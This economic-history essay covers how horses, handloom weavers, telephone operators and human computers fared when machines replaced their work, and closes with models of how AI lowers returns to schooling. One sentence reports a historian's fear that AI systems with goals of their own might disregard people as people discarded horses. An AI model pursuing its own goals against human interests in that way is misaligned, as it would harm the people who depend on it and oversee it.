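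This reserve may also shrink. Clark observed in 2006 that it had proved easier to make computers calculate engineering stresses than clean a hotel room, and warned that the past was "no guide to the future" if computing kept getting cheaper. He listed driving among the tasks that still needed people, and machines now do some of it. Once robots can also clean the room, workers will have to rely on jobs in which customers specifically want a human being, as racegoers want a horse.

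It also matters whether machines need people's remaining abilities. GitHub's agents still needed an engineer to direct them, but railways also needed horses, and for longer than AI agents have existed. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay, the author sketches a model in which firms choose between equipment that helps people and equipment that works alone. In this model, wages can hold up indefinitely if the equipment that helps people improves fast enough. If it improves by 1 or 2 percent a year while the equipment that works alone improves by 10 percent or more, firms invest in the latter and human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

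Defenders of the horse comparison therefore have a good answer to the usual objection that people have always found new work, because the same was true of horses until the early twentieth century. Horses had more work after the arrival of canals, railways and steam engines than before, and nobody could have predicted from that record what a more general substitute would do. The labourers' history is reassuring about machines that leave important work to people, but much less so about machines that can do everything, because labourers have never faced one.

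The comparison is weakest where it treats people only as workers. Horses owned nothing and had no say over the land that fed them. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution in California, notes that people were fond of horses, but not enough to keep setting aside so much land for their feed. Americans used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, and 5 million in 1960. Lowenstein fears that AI systems with goals of their own might treat people the same way. As long as people own the machines, however, the owners are in the farmer's position.

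Many people own very little, though. By Clark's figures for Britain, the lower-paid half of full-time workers received 29 percent of all wages in 2003–04, while the poorer half of people who died in 2003 left 11 percent of the wealth. If income came mainly from owning machines, and ownership were as unequal as wealth was then, many people would lose most of their income. Clark expected workers in that position to depend on the charity of their fellow citizens. Unlike horses, they could also use their votes to demand a share of what the machines produced.

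## Craft skill: handloom weavers and telephone operators

People with a specialised skill have more to lose when a machine takes it over than unskilled labourers did, because the labourers could take their general abilities from one job to another. Average wages for whole classes of workers show little about these specialists. Unusually good records survive for two such groups, the handloom weavers who made most of Britain's cotton cloth in the early nineteenth century and the women who connected telephone calls in American cities in the 1920s and 1930s.

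### How cheap yarn made weavers scarce

Machines took over spinning cotton into yarn before they took over weaving the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours by 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795. Weaving still needed a person at a loom, usually in a cottage, so cheap yarn raised demand for weavers' skill. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

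Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates later earnings by working back from the price of a standard cotton cloth:

weekly earnings = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

"Manufacturer" here means the merchant who supplied the yarn and sold the cloth. A good weaver made about two 29-yard pieces a week. By this measure, weavers pulled ahead of labourers in the late 1790s and stayed ahead for most of the next twenty years.

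Allen calculates that a piece sold for 279 pence on average between 1800 and 1814, and would have sold for 249 pence if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage. A weaver making two pieces a week therefore earned a scarcity rent of about 60 pence, or five shillings. Builders' helpers earned about 24 pence a day in the first decade of the century, so a good weaver's premium over a labourer was roughly 40 percent. Allen also writes that weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers in this period, but that can be true only of the best years.

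Weaving was not especially hard to learn and required little equipment. Thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. Weavers earned a rent because demand had grown faster than people could enter the trade, and newcomers would probably have eroded that rent even without the power loom.

### Why a slow machine was good enough

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built a power loom after a conversation on holiday in 1784. He spent about £30,000 improving it but never produced a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded in 1803, though his loom was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. Speed is usually measured in picks per minute, where a pick is one pass of the thread across the loom.

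| Loom | Picks per minute, allowing for stoppages |
|---|---|
| Handloom, good weaver | 65 |
| Horrocks's power loom, 1803 | 35 |
| Power looms by about 1820 | 65 |
| Roberts's power loom, 1822 | 76 |
| Power looms, 1836 | 100 |
| Power looms, 1842 | 130 |
| Power looms, 1860 | 200 |

Factory owners could make up for the looms' slow speed. They ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a cottage weaver actually worked about nine and a half. They hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. In 1803, another Stockport inventor patented a second machine, which coated the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom. This saved the weaver so much preparation that one worker with an assistant could run two looms.

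Allen then works out how fast a power loom had to be to be worth buying. He models a mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip, and assumes investors wanted a return of 10 to 15 percent a year. At the prices of 1800–14, the looms had to run at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the speed of Horrocks's machine. If weavers had earned no more than labourers, handwoven cloth would have been cheaper, and a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to compete. Looms that fast did not exist until about 1820, and much of the improvement came from firms that were already using slower ones.

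High wages made even a poor machine worth using, and a poor machine takes less money and time to develop than a good one. When a skill is scarce and well paid, people therefore have more reason to develop machines that replace it.

By the 1840s power looms had largely driven cotton handloom weavers out of business in Britain, and the same looms could weave linen with minor changes. But linen manufacturers in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, still used hand weavers, who worked for about a shilling a day. Death and emigration during the Famine then reduced the number of workers, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. The looms were also improving quickly, so rising wages cannot have been the only reason, but the long delay is hard to explain without low wages.

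Allen goes further, suggesting that people might never have invented the power loom if weavers' pay had not risen. The dates fit this claim less well. By his own estimates, weavers earned about as much as labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, when Cartwright was spending his fortune, and Horrocks began work in 1795, just before pay surged. High earnings better explain why a crude loom was worth using than why people had started trying to build one.

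### Pay fell long before the number of weavers did

Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the best available figures on the handloom weavers' decline.

| Year | Weekly earnings | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75 pence | 240,000 | – |
| 1833 | – | 213,000 | At least 100,000 |
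| 1850 | – | 40,000 | – |
| 1862 | – | 3,000 | – |

Allen dates the collapse in earnings to the 1820s, but by these figures weavers had lost more than half their pay by 1820. There were too few power looms then to explain most of the fall. Even if each wove twice as much in a week as a hand weaver, together they would have done the work of about 28,000 people, in a trade of 240,000. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, and war had repeatedly closed foreign markets. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and competition from power looms then kept it from ever recovering.

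Weavers also added to the oversupply by working longer. They were paid by the piece, so when the rate fell they could protect their income only by weaving more. In the best years they had reportedly worked four days a week. By the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, and one MP complained that the extra cloth was flooding the market.

### Why weavers stayed

From about 1815 a cotton factory worker earned more than a handloom weaver, and by 1820 the difference was about 25 percent. Yet the number of handloom weavers did not start to fall until after 1831. The historian David Landes thought they were too stubborn to give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but put more weight on the lack of other work. In 1820 factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving, and owners preferred women and children, who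 cost less and were easier to control.

Weavers had little chance of finding work in other trades. In an 1835 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Hand-loom Weavers*, the MP John Maxwell pointed out that farming districts already had more workers than they could employ. Unions in other trades kept weavers out because they feared an influx would lower their members' pay to the level of weavers' pay.

The lack of alternatives explains why weavers stayed at the handloom in the 1810s better than it explains why they stayed in the 1830s. By 1833 factories employed 75,000 weavers. One of Maxwell's opponents said that farm labourers were moving to the mill towns to fill power-loom jobs, for which handloom weavers were already half trained. By then the weavers' reluctance to enter factories probably mattered more than a lack of other work.

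They had reasons for it besides stubbornness. A cottage weaver chose his own hours and worked alongside his family. Younger children wound the bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and his wife took turns at the loom. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that a weaver who entered a mill fell "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'".

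Family work also kept the trade overcrowded for another generation. Another MP, Edward Baines, observed that weavers brought up their children to weave and so created more competition for themselves. This was a reasonable choice for families that needed their children's work immediately.

### The petitions for a minimum wage

Weavers asked Parliament several times to set a minimum price for their work. The MP George Rose proposed a bill in May 1808, although he told the Commons that he was acting on the weavers' wishes and did not believe in the principle. According to Hansard, Davies Giddy replied that weavers were poor because their wages had once been too high, which had drawn in more people than the trade could support. He argued that a minimum wage would encourage parents to put even more children into weaving. The Chancellor of the Exchequer added that employers would then keep only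 their best workers. Rose withdrew the proposal without a vote, and nine months later he called any minimum price for labour ["totally inadmissible"](Hansard).

A parliamentary committee considered further petitions in 1811. Its report, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, rejected both wage regulation and public money for the weavers. The committee argued that any case for restricting labour-saving machines would once have applied equally to the loom. It wrongly described the weavers' distress as temporary.

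After these refusals, weavers turned to strikes and to demands for the vote, which fewer than one in ten British men had before 1832. In April 1826, during a severe slump, weavers in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that 40 percent of the people in the area were handloom weavers.

Maxwell tried again in 1835, after two committees had gathered evidence of extreme poverty. He quoted a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned five and a half, although he worked two hours more each day. Another supporter pointed out that Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies for abolition, and offered to second a grant of the same size to the weavers. The government replied that a minimum wage would only raise false hopes. The Commons voted 129 to 41 against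 letting Maxwell introduce the bill.

The opponents' economic argument had some merit. If Allen is right about what made power looms profitable, a higher price for hand weaving would have led manufacturers to adopt them sooner. Maxwell himself conceded that manufacturers responded to higher wages by installing machinery. But this was an argument only against raising the price of hand weaving, which direct compensation would not have done. It did not show that weavers should bear the whole cost of a change that made cloth cheaper for everybody else.

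Weavers lost standing as well as income. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, remembered their district as a place of whitewashed houses and small flower gardens. By 1835, he said, the houses were filthy and the families were ashamed to be seen in public in their rags. Maxwell said that many weavers had stopped going to church because they had no decent clothes. Both men were arguing for the bill and may have chosen the most striking contrasts, but their examples suggest that a weaver's respectability had depended heavily on his pay. A weaver could earn more in a factory, but he would have to take orders and give up the independence he had at his loom. Even MPs who voted against the weavers praised them as a deserving class.

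### Telephone operators and the dial

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women in the United States. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Employers wanted a high school education, a pleasant voice, quick mental arithmetic and a calm temper. The job paid about as well as typing. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

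AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, began replacing local operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches in 1919, mainly because the network was growing. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so calls in large cities had to pass through more operators and labour costs rose quickly. By 1940, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials.

Cities switched to dial one at a time, and similar cities sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure what happened to operators. They searched company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates, and concentrated on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, where the whole system usually changed over at once.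 By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to know what became of individual operators, so they had to follow women from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which made them hard to trace. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial service with operators in cities that did not. They then subtracted the equivalent difference among similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, to avoid mistaking a local slump for an effect of the dial.

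| Effect of the switch on operators by the next census, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In any paid work | −4.1 | −2.6 (could be chance) | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Employment fell most among the oldest operators. Many of these women had made a career of the job, whereas most younger operators would soon have left it anyway. Among all the women still working, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. The census did not record pay until 1940, so this figure is based on the usual pay in each occupation and misses any pay cut a woman took within the same occupation.

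A government survey from 1933 covered 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after losing them, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

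### The women who came after

After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. The estimated change in their employment rate was +0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error is too wide for Feigenbaum and Gross to firmly rule out a fall of 0.66 points, the size of the loss in operator jobs.

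Changes in young women's jobs make such a fall less likely. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5 points. The shares in beauty parlour and office-machine work rose by less. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, who earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but their data could not rule out a change of as much as 10 percent.

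They think employers created new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had always wanted someone to take notes might now find one. The telephone probably did not create these jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialing, and dialing saved very little time per call.

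The recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women were less likely to find replacement jobs in cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, their employment did fall after the switch.

### Comparing the two trades

Both trades grew rapidly before machines replaced them, and in both cases the growth helped bring in the machines by making labor more expensive. Each weaver earned more, while a larger telephone network needed more operators for each call. Rising demand for a skill therefore gives workers some reason to worry, because rising labor costs encourage employers and inventors to mechanize the work.

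Weavers and operators lost out in different ways because they sold their work differently. Weavers sold cloth by the piece and could keep working at almost any price, so their pay collapsed while their numbers held up. Operators were employees, and AT&T stopped needing most of them. Freelance translators today are closer to the weavers' position, and call-centre employees to the operators'.

Young people could avoid the operators' losses more easily than the weavers'. When AT&T stopped hiring operators, girls leaving school looked for other jobs before they had spent any time learning the switchboard. Weavers' children learned the trade at home while the pay for it was falling. Nobody has traced those children across records as Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators, so it is unclear how quickly they left weaving. Factory jobs in cotton grew from 126,000 in 1820 to 452,000 in 1862, which must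 have helped, but factory workers' real pay barely rose between about 1820 and 1850.

The two trades differed most in what other work was available to displaced workers. Telephone operators held about 2 percent of women's jobs, and office work was expanding in most American cities. Handloom weaving employed about one British man in ten at its height and supported whole communities in parts of Lancashire. No nearby industry could have absorbed so many people in the 1820s.

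Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI could affect a much larger share of workers than the dial did, though they expect most automation today to happen more gradually. The range of tasks a technology can do also matters. Many young women who might have become operators found jobs as typists and secretaries, which also required literacy and careful attention. Those jobs were still open to them because the mechanical switch only connected calls. An AI system that can handle telephone enquiries can often draft letters and keep records too, so it may also do the work that displaced workers would otherwise turn to.

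## Calculation: how arithmetic stopped counting as a mark of intelligence

People once took skill at arithmetic as proof of a powerful mind, though few ever thought that of skill at weaving or connecting telephone calls. A phone now does arithmetic for free, which makes calculation the clearest completed case of a mental skill becoming cheap. The records show what happened to both the pay and the esteem for it.

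The historian of science Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that calculation declined from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970. Reading and writing, which schools had taught alongside it for thousands of years, kept their status. Much of this decline happened before electronic computers existed.

### Admiration for reasoning, contempt for drudgery

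In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people told stories about how well Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère did mental arithmetic as children, and took this skill as an early sign of mathematical genius. Some reformers also hoped that calculation could improve public life. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated the highest risk of convicting an innocent person that a just society could accept. He set the required probability of avoiding this error at 0.999993, which allows about seven errors in a million. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, suggests that this number sums up both what attracts people to the Enlightenment and what repels them.

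The same thinkers could look down on the labour of calculating. In Gross's *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, Daston explains that Condorcet advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because that would be merely mechanical. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two friends spent nearly five months calculating when Halley's comet would return, and it came in 1759, about a month off the date he had predicted. Grier (2001) reports in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* that Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a rival mathematician, dismissed the work as "more laborious than deep".

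People admired the understanding behind a calculation more than the effort of carrying it out. This distinction made little difference to anyone's reputation while the same person did both, but it began to matter when employers gave the two tasks to different people.

### De Prony's logarithm factory

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so navigators and surveyors depended on printed tables of them. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began work on new tables for the revolutionary government's decimal system. The plan included about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, and de Prony realised that even with three or four able helpers he would not live to finish it. Then he came across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker repeats one step, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

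In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, described a calculation project that divided the work among three groups. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas and did almost no arithmetic. Seven or eight planners, who knew a good deal of mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers and later checked the results. Sixty to eighty people did the remaining arithmetic, and nine-tenths of them knew only how to add and subtract. According to legend, many of them had been cooks and hairdressers for aristocrats who had fled or been guillotined.

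Babbage used a table of squares to explain how such people could produce advanced tables. The first five squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each gap is 2 larger than the one before. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to the last gap to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. The worker never has to multiply or even know what a square is. Logarithms need more columns of differences, and the planners have to supply fresh starting numbers from time to time, but the calculators' work is the same.

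De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers he thought least intelligent. This was only one manager's impression, but Babbage repeated it and built on it. If less intelligent people calculated more reliably, accuracy at arithmetic was not evidence of intelligence.

Babbage concluded from de Prony's project that dividing a job into steps lets an employer pay for only as much skill as each step needs. By his figures, a pound of English pins cost about 13 pence in wages when different people did different steps, but would have cost 46 pence if the best-paid man had done them all in the same time. By the same logic, it was wasteful to have a mathematician do sums. Babbage also concluded that the human calculators' work "may almost be termed mechanical", so a machine could do it. Grier reports Babbage's claim that his Difference Engine would have cut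 de Prony's workforce from 96 people to 12.

Babbage never completed a full version of the engine. De Prony's tables were never published in full either, and hardly anyone used them. But people were now describing arithmetic as mechanical work, even when it was done by hand.

### Hiring boys, then women

The first reliable calculating machine to reach the market, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers had sold only about 500 by 1865. As late as 1933, according to a survey of such machines, most scientific calculation still relied on mental arithmetic, writing and printed tables. For over a century, employers made calculation cheaper mainly by dividing it up and hiring lower-paid people, whose job title was "computer".

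In the eighteenth century, Britain's Astronomer Royal paid human computers around the country to work at home on the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators. Each followed written instructions to calculate a full month of positions or tides. One of them, a former Cornish miner named William Dunkin, had to move to a London office in 1831. For the rest of his life he regretted losing his home and independence. In 1838 his son Edwin, aged seventeen, started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, where he filled in printed forms from eight in the morning until eight at night.

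Historians disagree about how far Greenwich resembled a factory. *When Life Interrupts Science*, a history of the observatory's discipline, says that its director, George Airy, worked hard to deskill the boys' jobs. Daston considers the division of labour there fairly loose, and notes that Edwin Dunkin also took turns observing at night and rose to be president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Few boys can have expected such a career, because the observatory hired them as temporary staff and they usually left for clerical jobs. In 1888, according to *Staff reform* (2009), it had 15 computers under eight assistants.

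*The Greenwich Computers* (Jeffery, 2025) calls the boys' pay a pittance. Their superiors earned more, according to the salaries listed in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* (available at Dickens Journals Online). From 1890 the observatory also hired women who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and *Lady Computers* (Devoy, 2025) says they were paid the same rate as the teenage boys. One of them, Annie Russell, took a large pay cut to take the job, according to the High Altitude Observatory's *Annie Scott Dill Maunder (1868–1947)*.

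American employers made similar savings. The Harvard Observatory especially wanted to hire women because they accepted half the going rate for men, according to a New Atlantis review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human*. Langley, the US government's aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, began employing women as computers in 1935, with a group of five, and had trained about 400 by 1946 (McLennan and Gainer, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, 2012).

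| Workplace | Computers' pay | Pay for comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwich, nineteenth century | Boys: £36–£94 a year, most of them £36 | Assistants: £130–£470; Airy: £800 | Jeffery; Dickens Journals Online |
| Greenwich, early 1890s | Annie Russell: £48 a year | Her earlier pay: about £96 | High Altitude Observatory |
| Harvard, late nineteenth century | Women: half the men's rate | – | The New Atlantis |
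| Langley, 1940s | Junior computer: $1,440 a year | Junior engineer: $2,600 | McLennan and Gainer |

Langley could hire women cheaply because they had few better-paid options, not because their skill was common. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on 80 percent more. Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018) discusses a 1942 memorandum in which a visitor reported that the engineers themselves admitted the women calculated faster and more accurately than they did. But few laboratories would hire a woman as an engineer, and teaching, the main alternative, paid badly. Rowena Becker, who joined in 1942, had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina. Langley could pay her far less than it paid men and still more than double her income.

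By 1944 about half of all human computers were women, according to a Smithsonian magazine article on women programmers. One wartime contractor measured their work in "kilogirls", each equal to 1,000 hours of calculation. According to The New Atlantis, mathematicians also used the unit to rate calculating machines, much as engineers had rated steam engines in horsepower.

### What the first machines changed

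Calculating machines had become common in insurance, railway and census offices by the 1910s. They did not put human computers out of work, and Daston thinks they may even have led to more being employed, because offices took on larger calculations and needed people to operate the machines.

Leslie Comrie, who ran the *Nautical Almanac* office in the early 1930s, wanted to replace what he called "the old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms". He hired half a dozen unmarried women to operate machines under close supervision. For one set of tables of the Moon's position, leasing a punched-card machine and paying its operators would cost £607 in the first year, compared with £500 a year by the old methods. But overall, the new arrangements proved at least 20 percent cheaper, partly because of the lower wages. Harvard had halved the hourly cost of a human computer just by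 hiring women. The two offices are decades apart and did different work, but the comparison suggests that low wages did more than machinery to make calculation cheap before the Second World War.

Working with the machines was also tiring. Operators had to check every entry, and they made errors when their attention lapsed. Georges Bolle, a French railway accountant keen on efficiency, thought an employer could ask an operator to punch at most 300 cards in six and a half hours, and for only fourteen days in a row each month. Psychologists of the period regarded the ability to concentrate on tedious tasks as the highest expression of consciousness, but the women who did so all day gained no obvious prestige from it.

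Electronic machines sped up calculation much more, but by the time they arrived, it had already lost most of its standing. The US Army needed tables showing gunners where a shell would land. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* estimates that one calculation for these tables took around 30 hours by hand and 20 minutes on ENIAC, an electronic computer completed at the end of the war, after a day or two of setup. Once set up, ENIAC was about 90 times faster.

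### Did machines or cheap workers demote calculation?

Division of labour came first, but it did not always lower the standing of the people who did the work. In the mid-nineteenth century, the American *Nautical Almanac* gave its computers detailed instructions, as Greenwich did. Yet they included Maria Mitchell, later a professor of astronomy at Vassar College, and Simon Newcomb, who became a prominent astronomer and remembered the job as his entry into science. They worked largely where and when they liked. The comparison is imperfect, because their calculations may have been harder than the Greenwich boys', but it suggests that following instructions lowered a computer's standing mainly where the employer had also hired people of low rank.

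Low status also affected who got the job. The historian Mar Hicks told Smithsonian magazine that employers opened computing to women because they saw the work as rote and unskilled, although much of it required advanced mathematics. Men with elite educations generally avoided it. The work attracted people whom society already ranked low, which reinforced its low status. Langley classed even its chief computer as "subprofessional".

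Once an observatory could hire a schoolboy to do calculations for £36 a year, an astronomer gained little credit for doing his own and lost time he could have spent on something else. The Langley engineers accepted that calculation was necessary but felt that it wasted their experience.

Machines played a larger part in the declining reputation of calculating prodigies, people who could multiply long numbers in their heads. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence research, tested two of them. He had one compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris, who were used to adding prices mentally. The best cashier won at multiplying small numbers, and the prodigy won on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that prodigies had exceptional memory and attention, and he described them as otherwise unremarkable or even backward. By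 this time prodigies were performing in vaudeville.

Binet had some evidence for separating calculation from intelligence, but it came from only two prodigies and four cashiers. Gauss had been both a prodigy and a great mathematician, which Binet explained away by saying that such men lost the knack for calculation as their genius matured. Daston points out that books about calculating machines argued along similar lines that if a machine could calculate, then a mind that excelled at calculating must be rather like a machine.

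The occupation of computing and the talent for mental arithmetic seem to have lost standing for different reasons. Human computers were already poorly paid and poorly regarded in the 1830s, when few reliable calculating machines were in use, so cheap labour and divided work must explain most of the occupation's low standing. The talent kept some of its prestige until machines spread in the late nineteenth century. Class may also have contributed to the talent's loss of prestige, since Binet stressed that prodigies came from poor families.

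For centuries, an accurate result had been evidence that someone careful had produced it. By the 1920s machines were reliable enough for people to associate accuracy with automation instead, a change that cheap workers could not have caused. A shortage of schoolboys might have raised human computers' pay again, but no such shortage could do so once machines did the sums.

Daston argues that people responded to calculating machines by ceasing to regard calculation as intelligent and beginning to see human calculators as mechanical, rather than by calling the machines intelligent. "Machine intelligence" sounded like a contradiction until the later twentieth century, when researchers came to describe intelligence in terms of processes that a thinker need not be aware of.

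### Where the computers went

During the Second World War, people could still compete with calculating machines for a short time. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman arranged a race between a group of human computers and a set of punched-card machines. The two groups were level for two days, but the machines pulled ahead on the third because the people could not keep up their initial pace.

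Grier writes that the era of the human computer was fading fast by 1952, when two of the largest remaining groups finished building electronic machines. A Mathematical Association of America review of his book says electronic computers had replaced the large computing offices within two decades of the war. But Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes hand calculation as common until the 1980s, when there were enough electronic computers to meet demand. The large offices probably closed first, while small groups continued in individual laboratories.

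Many human computers went on to work with the new machines. Some operated them, and others recalculated results by hand to check the programs. Six women from the Army's computing section set up ENIAC's calculations and developed techniques that became basic to programming. The Army did not introduce them when it showed the machine to the press. Programming was not yet prestigious, and many people considered it as dull as the arithmetic.

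At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan led the segregated unit of Black women computers for nine years, until the laboratory desegregated computing in 1958 and she lost her management position. She then became an expert in the programming language Fortran and helped other women learn to program. Sue Finley, a computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, took a week-long Fortran course and wrote software for space missions for decades.

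These careers are well known partly because they went well. Nobody seems to have traced the later careers of computers as a group, so the share who became programmers is unknown. Comrie wrote in 1944 that computing suited girls in the years before marriage, and many probably left paid work. Earlier computers had fewer ways to move up. Elizabeth Webb Wilson, the top mathematics student in her class at George Washington University, calculated artillery tables during the First World War. She could not find another computing job afterwards and became a high school teacher.

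### Who moved up, and how

In Autor and Thompson's terms, arithmetic was a supporting task for mathematicians and engineers but the hardest task in many human computers' jobs. Cheap calculation therefore made mathematicians and engineers more productive. At Langley, a human computer could do more in a morning than an engineer alone could do in a day. Babbage also foresaw that a calculating engine would create work for mathematicians, who would have to find new methods, suited to the engine, for turning formulas into numbers.

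The people who planned the calculations gained most directly. At the *Nautical Almanac*, a superintendent used to tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit", and the tables would arrive four or five months later. After Comrie brought in machines, the same job required six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work made up 20 to 30 percent of the whole calculation. Daston regards this planning as a rehearsal for computer programming.

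A computer who wanted to move up needed training and an employer willing to recognise it. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician who ran a computing project for unemployed Americans from 1938, organised lunch-hour classes that led from elementary arithmetic to college calculus and beyond. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, already knew how to program but went five years without promotion. She transferred to research on sonic booms and later earned a doctorate in engineering. Around 1970 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory replaced the title "computer" with "engineer" and began to require an engineering degree from new staff. This raised the job's standing but shut out most women, because few had engineering degrees. Helen Ling, who supervised the group, got around the rule by hiring women as programmers and encouraging them to study for the degree while they worked.

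Demand for calculation also helped human computers find new work. Scientists wanted far more calculation than they could afford at the old price, and funding for the war and the space programme paid for much of it. Laboratories therefore needed programmers just as they stopped needing people to do sums. Programming was open to former human computers because the machines of the 1950s, unlike today's AI systems, could not choose a formula or write a program.

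## What has happened to pay for cognitive skill since 2022

Unlike the machines that replaced human computers, today's AI systems can do much of the work that people learn from books and courses. Chatbots built on these systems came into general use after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have more than three years of pay records since then. Average pay in the affected occupations has changed little, but there have been larger changes in the pay gaps between workers and in how many young people employers hire.

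Economists studying these changes often divide workers' knowledge into two kinds. Codified knowledge can be written down, taught and copied, like tax law or the rules of a programming language. Practice-based knowledge, also called tacit knowledge, is judgment that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as a caseworker's sense of which clients need closer attention. AI systems learn largely from written material, so codified knowledge should get cheaper first.

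### Why schooling should pay less

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, build a model on this distinction. A worker's output depends on both kinds of knowledge:

output = Q × F(E + M, T)

Here E is the codified knowledge a worker gained at school, M is the codified knowledge that machines supply, and T is practice-based knowledge gained through experience. Q covers demand and anything else that affects everyone in the occupation. Pay is proportional to output. The model adds E and M, so a unit of codified knowledge is equally useful whether it comes from a person or a machine. Practice-based knowledge enters separately, and machines do not supply it.

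Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and another, with an extra year of school, has 11, or 10 percent more. If machines then give everyone in the occupation another 10 units, the two workers have 20 and 21, a difference of only 5 percent. Both may produce more than before, but the extra year now adds proportionally less to output, and therefore to pay. Economists call this proportional difference in pay the return to schooling.

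The return also depends on how employers value codified knowledge relative to practice once it becomes abundant. For a small increase in machine knowledge, the model implies:

percentage fall in the return to schooling = (1 − ρθ) × percentage growth in E + M

θ is the share of output due to practice-based knowledge, and ρ measures how easily the two kinds of knowledge can replace each other. If they are complements, ρ is negative and the return falls faster. If they are substitutes, ρ is positive and the return falls more slowly. Since θ and ρ are both below 1, the return cannot rise.

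This result assumes that AI helps every worker in an occupation equally. If people with more schooling got much more out of AI, their lead could grow.

The model's prediction for experience is less definite. If practice complements codified knowledge, cheap codified knowledge makes each year of practice worth more, especially early in a career, when people learn fastest. But AI also makes some of the routines people learn through experience obsolete, and later in a career this loss can outweigh the gain.

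### Schooling and experience in American pay

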